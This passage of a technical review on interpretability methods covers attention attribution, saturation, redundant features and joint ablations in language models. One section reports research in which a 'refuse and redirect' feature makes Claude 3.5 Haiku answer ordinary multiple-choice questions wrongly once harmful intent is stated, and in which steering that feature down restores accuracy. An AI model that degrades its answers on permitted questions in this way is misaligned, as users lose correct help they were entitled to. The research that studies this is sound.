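The weight depends on the head and the two features' directions. The remaining terms cover biases and reconstruction errors. If C's activation is 2 on the query side, the matching key feature's activation is 5, and their weight is 2, the pair contributes 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 to the score.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads responded to features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt and uncle features from the keys at "Sally". This changed only how the selected heads computed their attention scores, not the information they could copy. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

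They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads for this result. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They attribute this difference to later heads starting to attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. This self-repair can make a feature that directs attention seem dispensable, and the feature's weight can also be misleadingly low.

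### A refusal feature that changes where the model looks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that one such feature had a large effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers. The model answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question, it answered 62 correctly (48.1%).

The model still seemed to distinguish the correct option from the wrong one, since a "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases. But the heads that normally attend to the correct option often attended more to the wrong one. This ruled out the explanation that the heads had selected the correct option and a later component had reversed their choice.

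The researchers traced the change to a query-side feature they call "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. Steering this feature negatively restored accuracy to 93%, or about 120 correct answers, a net gain of 58. They got the same result when they changed the feature only in the queries of some middle-layer heads, which shows that its effect on attention was enough to account for the recovery.

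The feature interacted with "harm detection" features on the keys, lowering the attention score. At one typical head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The feature's interaction with the "correct answer" feature, which one might expect it to act against, was negligible.

Steering down the "harm detection" feature on the correct option didn't reliably restore the answer. In the formula for query-key attribution, suppressing a query feature removes every product that contains it, while suppressing one key feature removes only its own products. The steering may have been unreliable because other features that detect harm supply similar products. Anthropic similarly suggests, as one explanation, that the model spreads harm detection over more features or layers than refusal. Steering the same feature up on the wrong option did raise accuracy,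 to 81%.

A graph with frozen attention would have no edge for the refusal feature's effect on these scores, even if that effect strongly changed the answer. But the published result is preliminary, and because it comes from negative steering, it doesn't show how many answers would have changed if the researchers had set the feature to zero.

### Saturated attention

Even when the gradient passes through attention, it can understate C's effect, because the attention may be saturated, as in the earlier example. Suppose the head divides its attention between two tokens, and C raises the right token's score relative to the other by 20, from −10 to 10. The gradient estimate for C, including its path through attention, is only about 0.105, although suppressing C lowers the margin by 5.6.

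Kramár and colleagues found many errors of this kind among the queries and keys of the language model Pythia-12B. In the toy model, their correction recovers C's whole effect by recomputing the attention shares. Removing C lowers the right token's share from almost 100% to almost zero, and the gradient gives 5.5 logits for a full share. Adding the direct contribution of 0.1 gives the correct total of 5.6. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model.

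Integrated gradients would also find C. With the ten points that Marks and colleagues use, the estimate is again about 5.6, because some points fall where the head's attention is divided between the tokens. If the plain gradient is small but either of these estimates is large, saturation is the likely cause. If all three are small but suppression with free attention has a large effect, the error has another cause.

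Saturation can also make a feature look too important. Suppose a feature supplies 5 of a score of 10. Query-key attribution assigns it half the score, but removing it leaves the right token with 99.3% of the attention and lowers the margin by only about 0.04. Query-key attribution explains scores, and Kamath and colleagues note that the attention pattern also depends on competition between positions. Researchers therefore need to recompute the attention shares before treating a feature's large share of a score as evidence that the model needs it.

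## How are features tested when no single one is needed?

A model may need both of two features to answer correctly (an AND structure) or at least one of them (an OR structure). Suppressing one feature at a time identifies both features in an AND pair but neither in an OR pair, where researchers must suppress both to change the answer. A necessity count of zero can therefore mean that a circuit's features are irrelevant or that they are useful but redundant.

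Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third structure to AND and OR, the ADDER, in which each input makes its own separate contribution. To sort the connections in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, they separately tested removing each one from a clean run and restoring it to a corrupted run. AND connections matter only in the removal test, OR connections matter only in the restoration test, and ADDER connections matter in both.

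They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect, but the sorting nearly guaranteed this result because its removal test had already passed over those connections. More informatively, almost all the OR connections into a component came from parts with the same function, while AND connections typically came from parts with different functions.

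### Overdetermination

Philosophers of causation call the OR case overdetermination. In a standard example, two fires reach a house at the same moment, and either would have burned it down. On the simple counterfactual test, something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. Neither fire passes, although the fires destroyed the house. Suppressing one feature and checking whether the answer changes is the same test, so it misses both features when either alone would be enough to produce the answer.

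A common solution is to test whether a feature is a necessary element of some sufficient set, which lawyers call the NESS test. In the toy model from the previous section, A adds 3 to the margin, B adds 2.5, C adds 0.1 and an opposing feature subtracts 1. With the opposing feature always on, A and B both pass because either alone is enough for the right answer. C fails because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient. Suppressing one feature at a time can't distinguish A and B from C, since the model still answers correctly without any one of the three.

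The repaired test is easy to pass in a model with many weak features. Eleven features like C would together outweigh the opposing feature by 0.1, and removing any one would reduce that margin to zero, so all eleven would pass. The test is therefore better for ruling features out than for ranking them.

Self-repair by a dormant backup is a different case, because A produced the answer in the original run, even though the model would have given the same answer without it. Philosophers call this preemption.

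### Interaction between features

Researchers can measure how two features combine by suppressing them separately and then together:

I(i, j) = E(i, j) − E(i) − E(j)

Here E is the drop in the margin after suppressing the features in brackets. The table gives three examples, each with an original margin of 4.6.

| Structure | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | I(A, B) | Necessary features |
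|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| AND | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 | 2 |
| Additive | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |

A positive interaction means that each feature compensates when the other is suppressed. A negative one means that their effects overlap, so suppressing one feature already does some of the damage that suppressing the other would do.

The features in the additive pair don't interact, but the answer flips only when both are suppressed. If the right answer's original margin were 2 instead of 4.6, suppressing either feature would flip the answer. The same pair can therefore behave like an OR or an AND depending on that margin, so researchers should report interactions and flips separately.

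Testing pairs can also miss redundancy among larger groups. If any one of three features is enough, suppressing one or two of them has no effect, and only suppressing all three does. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of replacing a set of components equals the sum of their single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. For the 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, that is about 67 million terms.

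A component also interacts with the rest of the model, so removing it from a clean run and restoring it to a corrupted run can give different scores. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both tests on the name-completion task. The rank correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, and 0.51 when it differed more from the clean one. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell to 0.15. A researcher who compares only very similar prompts may therefore underestimate how much a model's components interact.

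### Searching for a minimal set

Testing every subset of n features takes 2ⁿ runs, because each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, but 20 features would require about a million runs. The 55 nodes that remained in the acronym graph at the 80% threshold would require about 3.6 × 10¹⁶, which would take over a million years at a thousand runs per second. Testing every pair of those nodes takes only 1,485 runs, and testing every triplet takes 26,235.

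A search for one minimal flipping set is much cheaper:

1. Suppress features one after another, in order of attribution, until the answer flips.
2. Restore them one at a time. If the answer stays flipped, leave the feature restored. If the right answer returns, suppress the feature again.

This takes at most two runs per feature. In the toy model, after A and then B are suppressed, restoring either one brings back the right answer, so the set is A and B.

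The method assumes that suppressing more features never brings back the right answer. This assumption fails in the toy model, where the margin is −0.9 with A and B suppressed but rises to 0.1 when the opposing feature is suppressed too. Researchers can reduce the problem by searching only among features that support the answer, and they should test the smaller subsets of any set they find.

A model may also have many minimal flipping sets. Suppose five features add 1 each and other features subtract 2.5, leaving a margin of 2.5. Suppressing any three of the five flips the answer, so there are ten minimal sets, and each feature belongs to only six of them. The search returns just one set, which depends on the order of removal.

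Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that existing methods that remove connections one by one detected only some of the OR connections, and that the search order affected which ones. They also report that gradient-based methods detected none. The likely reason is saturation, since an OR structure with every input active barely responds to a small change in one of them. A search that orders features by attribution may therefore reach redundant ones late. Recalculating the attributions after each removal should help, because one redundant feature's gradient may grow once the other is gone.

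*A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) describes a method that isn't specific to language models. It adds features in many random orders and records what each contributes when added. If two features are redundant, whichever is added first makes the whole contribution, whereas the second should make it if they work only together.

Cumulative removal can also mislead when researchers average the results over many prompts. *From Correlation to Cause* removed GPT-2's name features in order of how selectively they responded to a name. The average margin fell from 3.71 to 3.60 after one removal, 3.47 after five and 3.33 after fifteen. Each feature matters mainly when its own name is the answer, so most of the removals had almost no effect on any one prompt. The small average drop therefore doesn't show that the fifteen features can substitute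 for one another. A test for redundancy should remove features that support the same answer on the same prompt.

### Removing a direction instead of its carriers

Sometimes a signal is spread over so many units that finding them all is impractical. Researchers can then remove the signal itself. If u is a direction of length 1 and h is a layer's output, they compute

h′ = h − (h · u) × u

which leaves nothing along u and changes nothing else in the output. Suppose fifty units each add 0.1 along u, for a total of 5. Zeroing one unit leaves 4.9, while this formula removes all 5.

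In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) tried both approaches on a 125-million-parameter language model. Some units in each MLP computed explicit logical combinations, such as "A but not B", which made some of these units easy to interpret. One unit in the first layer distinguished very common tokens, such as "the" and punctuation, from content words.

Zeroing that unit's output changed the model's next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a change of at most about 0.1% in a token's probability. But removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction did. For a unit that responds to sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. The increase in loss was also larger where the signal should matter, by a factor of 1.6 for the first direction and 4.2 for the second.

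Oskin concludes that researchers who ablate only single units in a redundant network will systematically underestimate what matters. The experiment supports this, but the ratios probably exaggerate the difference because a layer's output usually varies little along a random direction, so removing that direction changes the output very little. A fairer control would be a direction along which the output varies as much as it does along the tested direction. The ratios also don't show how many predictions changed.

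Removing a direction is a joint ablation, because it cancels whatever any unit in that layer writes along that direction. This can show that the model uses a signal without showing which units supply it. If several dictionary features have similar decoder directions, suppressing one may leave most of their shared signal in place.

### Do real features cover for each other?

GPT-2's name mover heads and their backups compensate for one another when one is removed. Gong and colleagues report that removing all eleven heads together lowered the margin by 1.30, while the effects of removing each one separately add up to only 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects. The average margin was still 1.27 without the name movers and backups, so they aren't the model's only source of the right answer.

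Oskin found a similar pattern across layers. Removing the logical units from one layer at a time produced increases in loss that added up to about 3.5 nats, while removing them from all twelve layers at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, found the opposite in Geneformer, a transformer that reads gene activity in individual cells instead of text. Kendiukhov chose eight triplets of dictionary features, most of them from the same biological pathway, and ablated every combination of features within each triplet. Kendiukhov measured the resulting changes in 5,000 cases where a later feature responded to a triplet.

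The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the three single effects (subadditive) in 94.1% of these cases and larger (superadditive, or synergistic) in only seven, or 0.14%. Among triplets from the same pathway, the joint effect averaged 0.59 times the sum. An earlier study by Kendiukhov found 0.74 for pairs.

Kendiukhov interprets this as massive redundancy, with each feature carrying a copy of the same information, and concludes that the features don't form logical gates that need several inputs at once. Under the formula for I(i, j), however, redundancy of this kind would give the opposite result. If either of two copies were enough, removing one would have no effect and removing both would have a large effect, so the joint effect would exceed the sum of the individual effects. A joint effect below the sum is consistent with features that are needed together, that form a chain, or that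 have overlapping effects.

The measure may account for part of the result. When tracing connections in the same model, Kendiukhov used Cohen's d, the average change divided by its spread across cells. Suppose two features have equal and independent effects. Removing both doubles the average change but also increases the spread by a factor of √2, so the joint score is 0.71 of the sum of the individual scores. The same calculation gives 0.58 for a triplet. These values are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59. If the triplet scores also use Cohen's d, independent features could produce most of the apparent overlap.

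### Groups that matter and groups that don't

Joint ablation can also show that a model can do without an entire group of highly credited features. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) has examples of both outcomes. The researchers added a direction for a concept such as "bread" to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They wanted to know which features led it to answer yes.

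Researchers scored each dictionary feature by its direct attribution to the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits. In order of score, they replaced the activations of progressively more features with those from runs without an injected concept. Replacing the features that most strongly promoted "No" cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. An injected concept normally makes many of these features less active, so the replacement raised their activations. The result shows that the model's ability to report a detection depends largely on these features becoming less active.

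By contrast, replacing the activations of the 200 features with the highest attributions in favor of "Yes" had no meaningful effect on detection. Redundancy within the group can't explain this, because all 200 were replaced together. One possible explanation is that many of them promote "Yes" about equally with or without an injected concept, so the replacement hardly changes their activations.

The features that detect the injected concept and suppress the "No" features sit earlier in the circuit. The researchers call them evidence carriers and count hundreds of thousands. Removing the top-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly, so no small group of them is necessary. The researchers also measured their joint effect on the most important "No" feature, rather than on the final answer. Removing all of that feature's evidence carriers roughly doubled its activation in the six examples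 shown, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Removing features with weak attributions left its activation near the normal level.

### A circuit with no indispensable connection

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tried to find as many different circuits as possible for the same task. Their search selects connections between GPT-2's attention heads and MLPs, and penalizes overlap with circuits already found. A successful circuit must perform the name-completion task with every other connection set to zero.

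Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both got every prompt right. After 20 searches, 11 connections were common to all the circuits. With so few left, the researchers could test subsets exhaustively, and they found a chain of three connections that gave the right answer on 86.7% of prompts by itself. The chain runs from the input to the first MLP, then to one late attention head, then to the output.

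They then removed parts of this chain from the full model, leaving everything else on. Removing any one of the three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%, and removing the third made almost no further difference. The model therefore needs two of the three connections, but no particular one. Guessing between the two names would give 50% accuracy, so at 31% the model favored the wrong name on most prompts.

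In a chain, cutting one link should stop the signal, so cutting a second should add nothing. Here the second cut does add to the effect, so the connections must also matter through routes outside the chain, and the three-connection circuit doesn't fully describe their role.

A search that excluded all three connections found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. But when Chen, Jin and colleagues split the prompts into two sets by the order of the names, they found working circuits for each set without any of the three. So whether a group is necessary can depend on which prompts a researcher counts as one task.

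Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task are active side by side in the normal model, instead of one being a backup for another. Their removal tests complicate this conclusion, because removing either of the two large circuits left accuracy at 46%. If each were a complete alternative, the model should still have been able to do the task using the other. The failure may be due to the 96 connections the circuits share, or the connections outside both circuits, which the search sets to zero, may push toward the wrong name when they are on. The search also favored circuits whose removal breaks the task. A circuit that is sufficient when everything else is off may not be sufficient in the running model, so finding many such circuits is only weak evidence that the model uses all of them.

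### Does removing enough of anything break a model?

Birardi and Paulo's random controls showed that a large intervention can remove an answer regardless of which features it targets. The same could be true of joint ablations, and the best check is to remove other sets of features of the same size. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, ran this check on four models, using sentences that call for either a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a word like "storm".

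They ranked the connections between components by integrated gradients, then replaced the activations on the top 20 with those from the matching sentence. Their faithfulness score is 1 if the model behaves normally and 0 if it behaves as though it had read the matching sentence. For comparison, they did the same to nine other groups of 20, taken in order from ranks 21 to 200, and to 100 random groups from the same range.

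| Model | Faithfulness without the top 20 | Lowest score, nine ranked groups | Lowest score, 100 random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 |

Removing any 20 connections is clearly not enough to cause the collapse. The control is demanding because the other groups also came from the highest-ranked connections. But the groups match only in the number of connections, and the top 20 may carry much larger differences between the two sentences. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model needs all 20. The connection from the input to the first MLP ranks among the highest and could cause much of the damage by itself.

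Punzo and colleagues also searched for a backup circuit after removing the top 20 features. The best one reached a faithfulness of only 0.016 to 0.056. This adds little to the ablation result, because the full model without those features had scored about the same.

In Oskin's experiment, by contrast, a size-matched control considerably weakened the evidence that the model depended on its logical units in particular. Removing all the logical units from the fully trained model raised the loss by 5.16 nats, but removing an equal number of ordinary units raised it by 4.63. Earlier in training, the figures were 3.20 and 1.11. Oskin concludes that most of the growth in damage during training was generic, and that only a narrow difference between the two kinds of unit remained at the end.

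Removing more heads doesn't always do more damage, though. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small with those from a prompt with different names, the margin fell by 3.68. Replacing only the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by more. The other heads evidently pushed the model toward the wrong answer once the circuit's outputs were replaced.

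Size-matched controls show that the choice of parts matters, but they don't rule out that every task needs the chosen parts. Testing for this requires the same intervention on other tasks. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tried a closely related task, starting the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and letting it name the concept. The intervention on the "No" features cut detection of injected concepts by about three-quarters but reduced correct naming by only a fifth, from 57.7% to 46.2%.

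A suitable test of the animacy circuit would be to ablate the same 20 connections while the model chooses between "is" and "are". The activations should again come from a matching sentence, but with a subject that differs in number. If the model then also chose the wrong verb form, the 20 connections would probably be part of a general route for information about words rather than a circuit for animacy.

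## Why do similar-looking circuits have different numbers of necessary features?

Two circuits can contain the same features with the same weights and still have different numbers of necessary features. Suppose that suppressing each of five features on its own lowers the margin by 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4 logits, and that these effects are additive, so the features together contribute 5.7 logits. The margin is 5.7 minus the amount the rest of the model subtracts, which varies from prompt to prompt. A feature is necessary if its own effect is larger than the margin.

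| Rest of the model | Margin | Necessary features when set to zero | Necessary features when set to −2 times their activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.7 | 1.0 | 3 | 5 |
| −3.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 3 |
| −3.2 | 2.5 | 0 | 3 |

A graph pruned to these five features would look the same for all three prompts. The counts differ because the model is more confident on some prompts than on others, and because the stronger intervention triples every effect. (At −2, suppressing the fourth feature brings the margin of 1.8 to exactly zero, which isn't a flip.)

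To see how far this arithmetic applies to real models, researchers have to suppress parts of a circuit as well as the whole.

### From "Scar" to "Simba"

In an essay of October 2026, covered in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that a model's own neurons are much easier to interpret than most researchers had thought. Excerpts on the blog thezvi include his estimate that roughly 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is presumably one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative.)

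Yavuz describes a demonstration from the essay in which Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar". Goodfire had found a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons in an attribution graph. When these were removed, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24, compared with 0.91 when 18 random neurons from the same layers were removed.

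The random control makes it unlikely that removing 18 arbitrary neurons would have had the same effect. The model also wasn't close to changing its answer. If "Scar" has a probability of 0.91, "Simba" can have at most 0.09, so the margin in the control run was at least ln(0.91/0.09), about 2.3.

Goodfire removed all 18 neurons together, so anywhere from 0 to 18 of them could be individually necessary. Yavuz notes that the public write-up doesn't explain how Goodfire chose the size of the group, how it removed the neurons, or what happens when only some are removed. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda's related worry about the essay as a whole is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but can't be sure they understand all of it, since it could have a different role in combination with another neuron.

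### How many neurons does the flip take?

Yavuz tested how much of such a group a flip requires by producing the same kind of change in three smaller models. The test used 20 questions that each combine two facts. For example, answering "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires the facts that the main character is Simba and that Scar killed Simba's father. Yavuz calls the intermediate answer, "Simba", the bridge and uses it as the rival in the margin.

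The models got almost all the separate facts right but combined them correctly in only 11 or 12 of the 20 questions. Their typical mistake was to answer with the bridge. Yavuz kept the questions where a model got both steps and the full question right with a margin of at least 1.

For each of these questions, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Yavuz then repeated this for all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

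| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest flipping set, by question | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Flipped by a single neuron | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Two flipping sets with no neuron in common | 3 | 7 | 7 |

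No question needed all 12 neurons for a flip, and most needed five or fewer. For the Lion King question, the smallest flipping set had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Most of the flips also appeared in the models' written answers, which began with the bridge for 9 questions in Qwen, 9 in Llama and 8 in Gemma.

A single neuron flips the answer in 8 of the 32 combinations of model and question, so the necessity count is at least one in those 8 and zero in the other 24. The zero counts probably hold beyond the 12 neurons, because Yavuz had first tested 300 neurons one at a time for each question and included the six with the largest effects. If none of those six flipped the answer, none of the 300 would have.

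The models also differed on the seven questions that qualified in all three. Suppressing a single neuron flipped none of these in Qwen, one in Llama and two in Gemma. Qwen had the largest margins, so the worked example would predict this order. These results don't show that Qwen spreads its computation over more neurons.

These counts are specific to one intervention. Copying activations from the first step lowered the right answer's logit by a median of 3.7 and raised the bridge's by 4.1, so it pushed the model toward "Simba" as well as away from "Scar". Zeroing a separately selected group of 12 lowered the right answer's logit by more (5.4) but raised the bridge's by only 2.7.

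The written answers also show the difference. When asked what language people speak in the country whose capital is Madrid, Qwen still answered "Spanish" after the zeroing but answered "Spain" after the copying. When asked where the painter of the Mona Lisa was born, it answered "France" after the zeroing, which is neither the right answer nor the bridge.

Yavuz also copied activations into the first group from a different two-step question. This reduced the margin by a median of 85% to 92%, depending on the model, compared with 152% to 189% for activations from the matching first step. Much of the effect therefore came from losing the right activations rather than supplying the bridge, but the typical answer flipped only with the matching activations.

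### Two flipping sets with no neuron in common

In 17 of the 28 cases where intervening on the full group flipped the answer, Yavuz found two sets that shared no neuron and could each flip it alone. The answer therefore depends on both sets, so this is not an OR structure, though it may sound like one.

The five additive features behave in the same way. At a margin of 2.5, suppressing the features worth 2.0 and 0.6 flips the answer, and so does suppressing those worth 1.5 and 1.2. Neither pair can replace the other, and the model needs some contribution from each. Yavuz asks how much intervention is needed to change the answer. A researcher's ability to break the answer by suppressing either pair doesn't mean that the model has two ways to produce it.

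When effects are additive, two non-overlapping sets can both flip the answer only if their combined effect is more than twice the margin. A total effect of 5.7 therefore rules out non-overlapping flipping sets at any margin of 2.85 or more. In Yavuz's results, such sets were also less common at larger margins. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. In the other nine high-margin cases, any two flipping sets shared at least one neuron. The four cases that even the full group failed to flip all had margins of 4.6 or more.

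Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen, and describes the analysis as exploratory. The comparison also mixes different questions and models, so something other than the margin could explain part of the difference. The pattern is probably real, since simple arithmetic predicts the same direction, but the contrast between 13 of 15 and 4 of 13 may exaggerate it.

Adding up the effects of single neurons predicts their combined effect fairly well here. The sum explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, although the real effects were about a fifth smaller than the sum. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted noticeably. For groups like these, the number of necessary neurons depends mainly on how large the single effects are compared with the margin. However, the method favors that result, because Yavuz selected neurons for their individual effects and could have missed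 any that matter only in combination.

Small changes in the definition of a flip also matter. Exact ties between two logits are common in low-precision arithmetic. When Yavuz stopped counting them as flips after a review, the number of Qwen questions with separate flipping sets fell from four to three, and three of the smallest sets changed size. Loosening the standard has a much larger effect. The 12 neurons from the capital questions never came close to causing a flip, but when a set had to produce only half of the whole group's effect, each question had between 15 and 306 minimal sets.

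### Reuse without necessity

So far, each count comes from one prompt, but many published circuits combine the results of hundreds. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* covers six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers took the 10% of a model's parts with the highest attribution. A task's circuit consists of the parts that appear for at least half of the prompts, and its reuse score is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers. Its necessity score compares two joint ablations:

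necessity = (accuracy without a random control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

Suppose the intact model is right 90% of the time, removing the control set lowers accuracy to 81%, and removing the circuit lowers it to 27%. The necessity is then (0.81 − 0.27)/0.90 = 0.6. The score would be zero if both removals lowered accuracy to 27%, or if neither lowered it at all. A score near zero can therefore mean that removing the circuit does no harm, or that it does no more harm than removing the control set.

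Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were similar from prompt to prompt, with median reuse of 89% when integrated gradients selected the parts. Yet on one task, evaluating Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", reuse was high and necessity was low. This may be partly because the models were poor at the task. Gemma-2-2B got 51% of the test prompts right, about the same as guessing, so its accuracy could not fall much further. Qwen3-4B got 88% of the training prompts right, so a low necessity score for that model would be better evidence that its circuit doesn't matter.

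The task of completing a sentence with the right name doesn't have this problem, because every model almost always got it right. For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers also built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features. In the name-completion task, 256 features appeared in the circuits for at least half the prompts, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. But when they ablated the top 10% of features for each prompt separately, the log probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats, enough to make almost any answer practically impossible.

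They conclude that the shared features represent the wording of the prompt, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. On this account, a researcher who tested only the shared circuit would find no necessary features, even if each prompt had its own.

The comparison is imperfect because the two ablations differ in size and in how their effects were measured. Across the tasks, between about 10,700 and 31,100 features received a score on each prompt, so the top 10% would be roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features, at least four times as many as the 256 shared ones. The shared features, like GPT-2's name features, could also have contributed to the margin without affecting accuracy.

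### When the attribution method changes the circuit

The researchers also compared integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP), which uses a single backward pass and treats attention patterns, normalization and parts of other nonlinear steps as constants. The two methods' scores for the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

The overlap between two whole circuits is the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either. For heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 when integrated gradients produced both. The choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

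For these circuits, integrated gradients gave much higher necessity scores than RelP (0.56 against 0.11), but some of the difference may come from mismatched controls, so the scores don't establish that it is the better method. The researchers meant each control set to have the same number and type of parts as the circuit, drawn from the rest of the model. But the integrated-gradients circuits contained most of the MLP blocks in every model, averaging between 20 and 24 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B, which left too few for the controls to match.

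Circuits of individual neurons don't have this problem, because there are many more neurons to choose from. The two methods' neuron circuits had almost the same average necessity, 0.49 and 0.50, even though they consisted mostly of different neurons, with an overlap of only 0.16.

### Circuits that change with the wording

Even for one task and one attribution method, a model may use different circuits for different wordings. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for every name-completion prompt that a model answered correctly. The 3,000 prompts used 15 wordings, each with the two names in either order, and 100 examples of each combination.

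The method starts from the parts of the model that directly affect the answer. For each attention head among them, it looks for a small set of incoming signals whose removal would lower the head's attention to a particular token below a chosen threshold. It then repeats the search on the parts that sent those signals.

None of the three models had a single circuit for the task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. A sentence beginning "When Mary and John went to the shop" tended to have a different circuit from one beginning "When John and Mary went to the shop", even if the right answer was the same. In Pythia-160M, which is similar in size and design, the circuits fell into groups according to wording instead, and the order of the names made little difference. Gemma-2-2B showed no sharp division of either kind.

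Franco and colleagues found the clearest groups when they compared the directions of the signals as well as the components they connect. The groups were less clear when they compared only the heads and MLPs, or only the connections between them. Two circuits can therefore look alike in a diagram of components even though their components pass on different information.

These circuits have no counts of necessary features, because the threshold applies to a head's attention rather than to the model's answer. They still affect which prompts can be compared fairly. In GPT-2, even swapping the two names to balance a set of prompts may replace one circuit with another.

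Yavuz's question-specific groups were more stable. On rephrased questions, the subsets' effects ranked almost the same as on the original wording, with median rank correlations of 0.97 or 0.98. The number of necessary features could still change, because the ranking doesn't measure the margin. If the new wording raises the margin from 1.0 to 1.8, the count in the worked example drops from three to one, even though each feature's effect stays the same.

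### Working against a default answer

Hanna and Ameisen's study of "a" and "an" shows how similar features can matter in one case but not in another. When a Qwen3 model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", it has to choose the article before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen call a feature that is active on the last word of the prompt a planning feature if it promotes the upcoming noun or if that noun appears in at least half of the texts that activate the feature most strongly.

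They set all the planning features to zero on the prompts that each model got right. This made the correct article less likely when it was "an", but had almost no effect when it was "a". The circuits for the two articles contained roughly the same number of planning features.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning features matter more when the model has to overcome its usual preference. "A" is the more common article, and small models chose it every time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model favors "a" by 2 logits before it takes the noun into account, and that planning features add 3 logits to whichever article fits the noun. When "an" fits, it leads by 1 logit, and removing the planning features puts it 2 behind. When "a" fits, it leads by 5, and removing them still leaves it 2 ahead. The features add the same amount in both cases, but the model needs them only for "an". The experiment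 measured probabilities for whole groups of features, so it doesn't show how many single features could flip the article.

The number of active planning features also changed with model size. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models seldom had any. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer on the "an" prompts they got wrong than on those they got right, while the 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases. The necessity count for "a" could therefore be zero in the smallest model because it has no planning features to test, and zero in the largest because it has many but gives the same answer without them.

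Multiplying the planning features by five greatly improved the models' choice of "an" on prompts they had got wrong, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying random features didn't help. So the planning features can push a model toward the right article when they are stronger than usual.

The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features but froze all the others. Much of the influence evidently passes through later features that promote one article or the other. Freezing later features could therefore lower the count of necessary features, even for the same prompt and model.

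### How the dictionary divides the computation

The dictionary determines what counts as one feature, so the number of necessary features can change even when the model and its answer stay the same. In the worked example with a margin of 1.8, only the feature worth 2.0 is necessary. If another dictionary splits that feature into two worth 1.0 each, the count falls to zero. If a dictionary instead combines the features worth 1.5 and 1.2 into one worth 2.7, the count rises to two.

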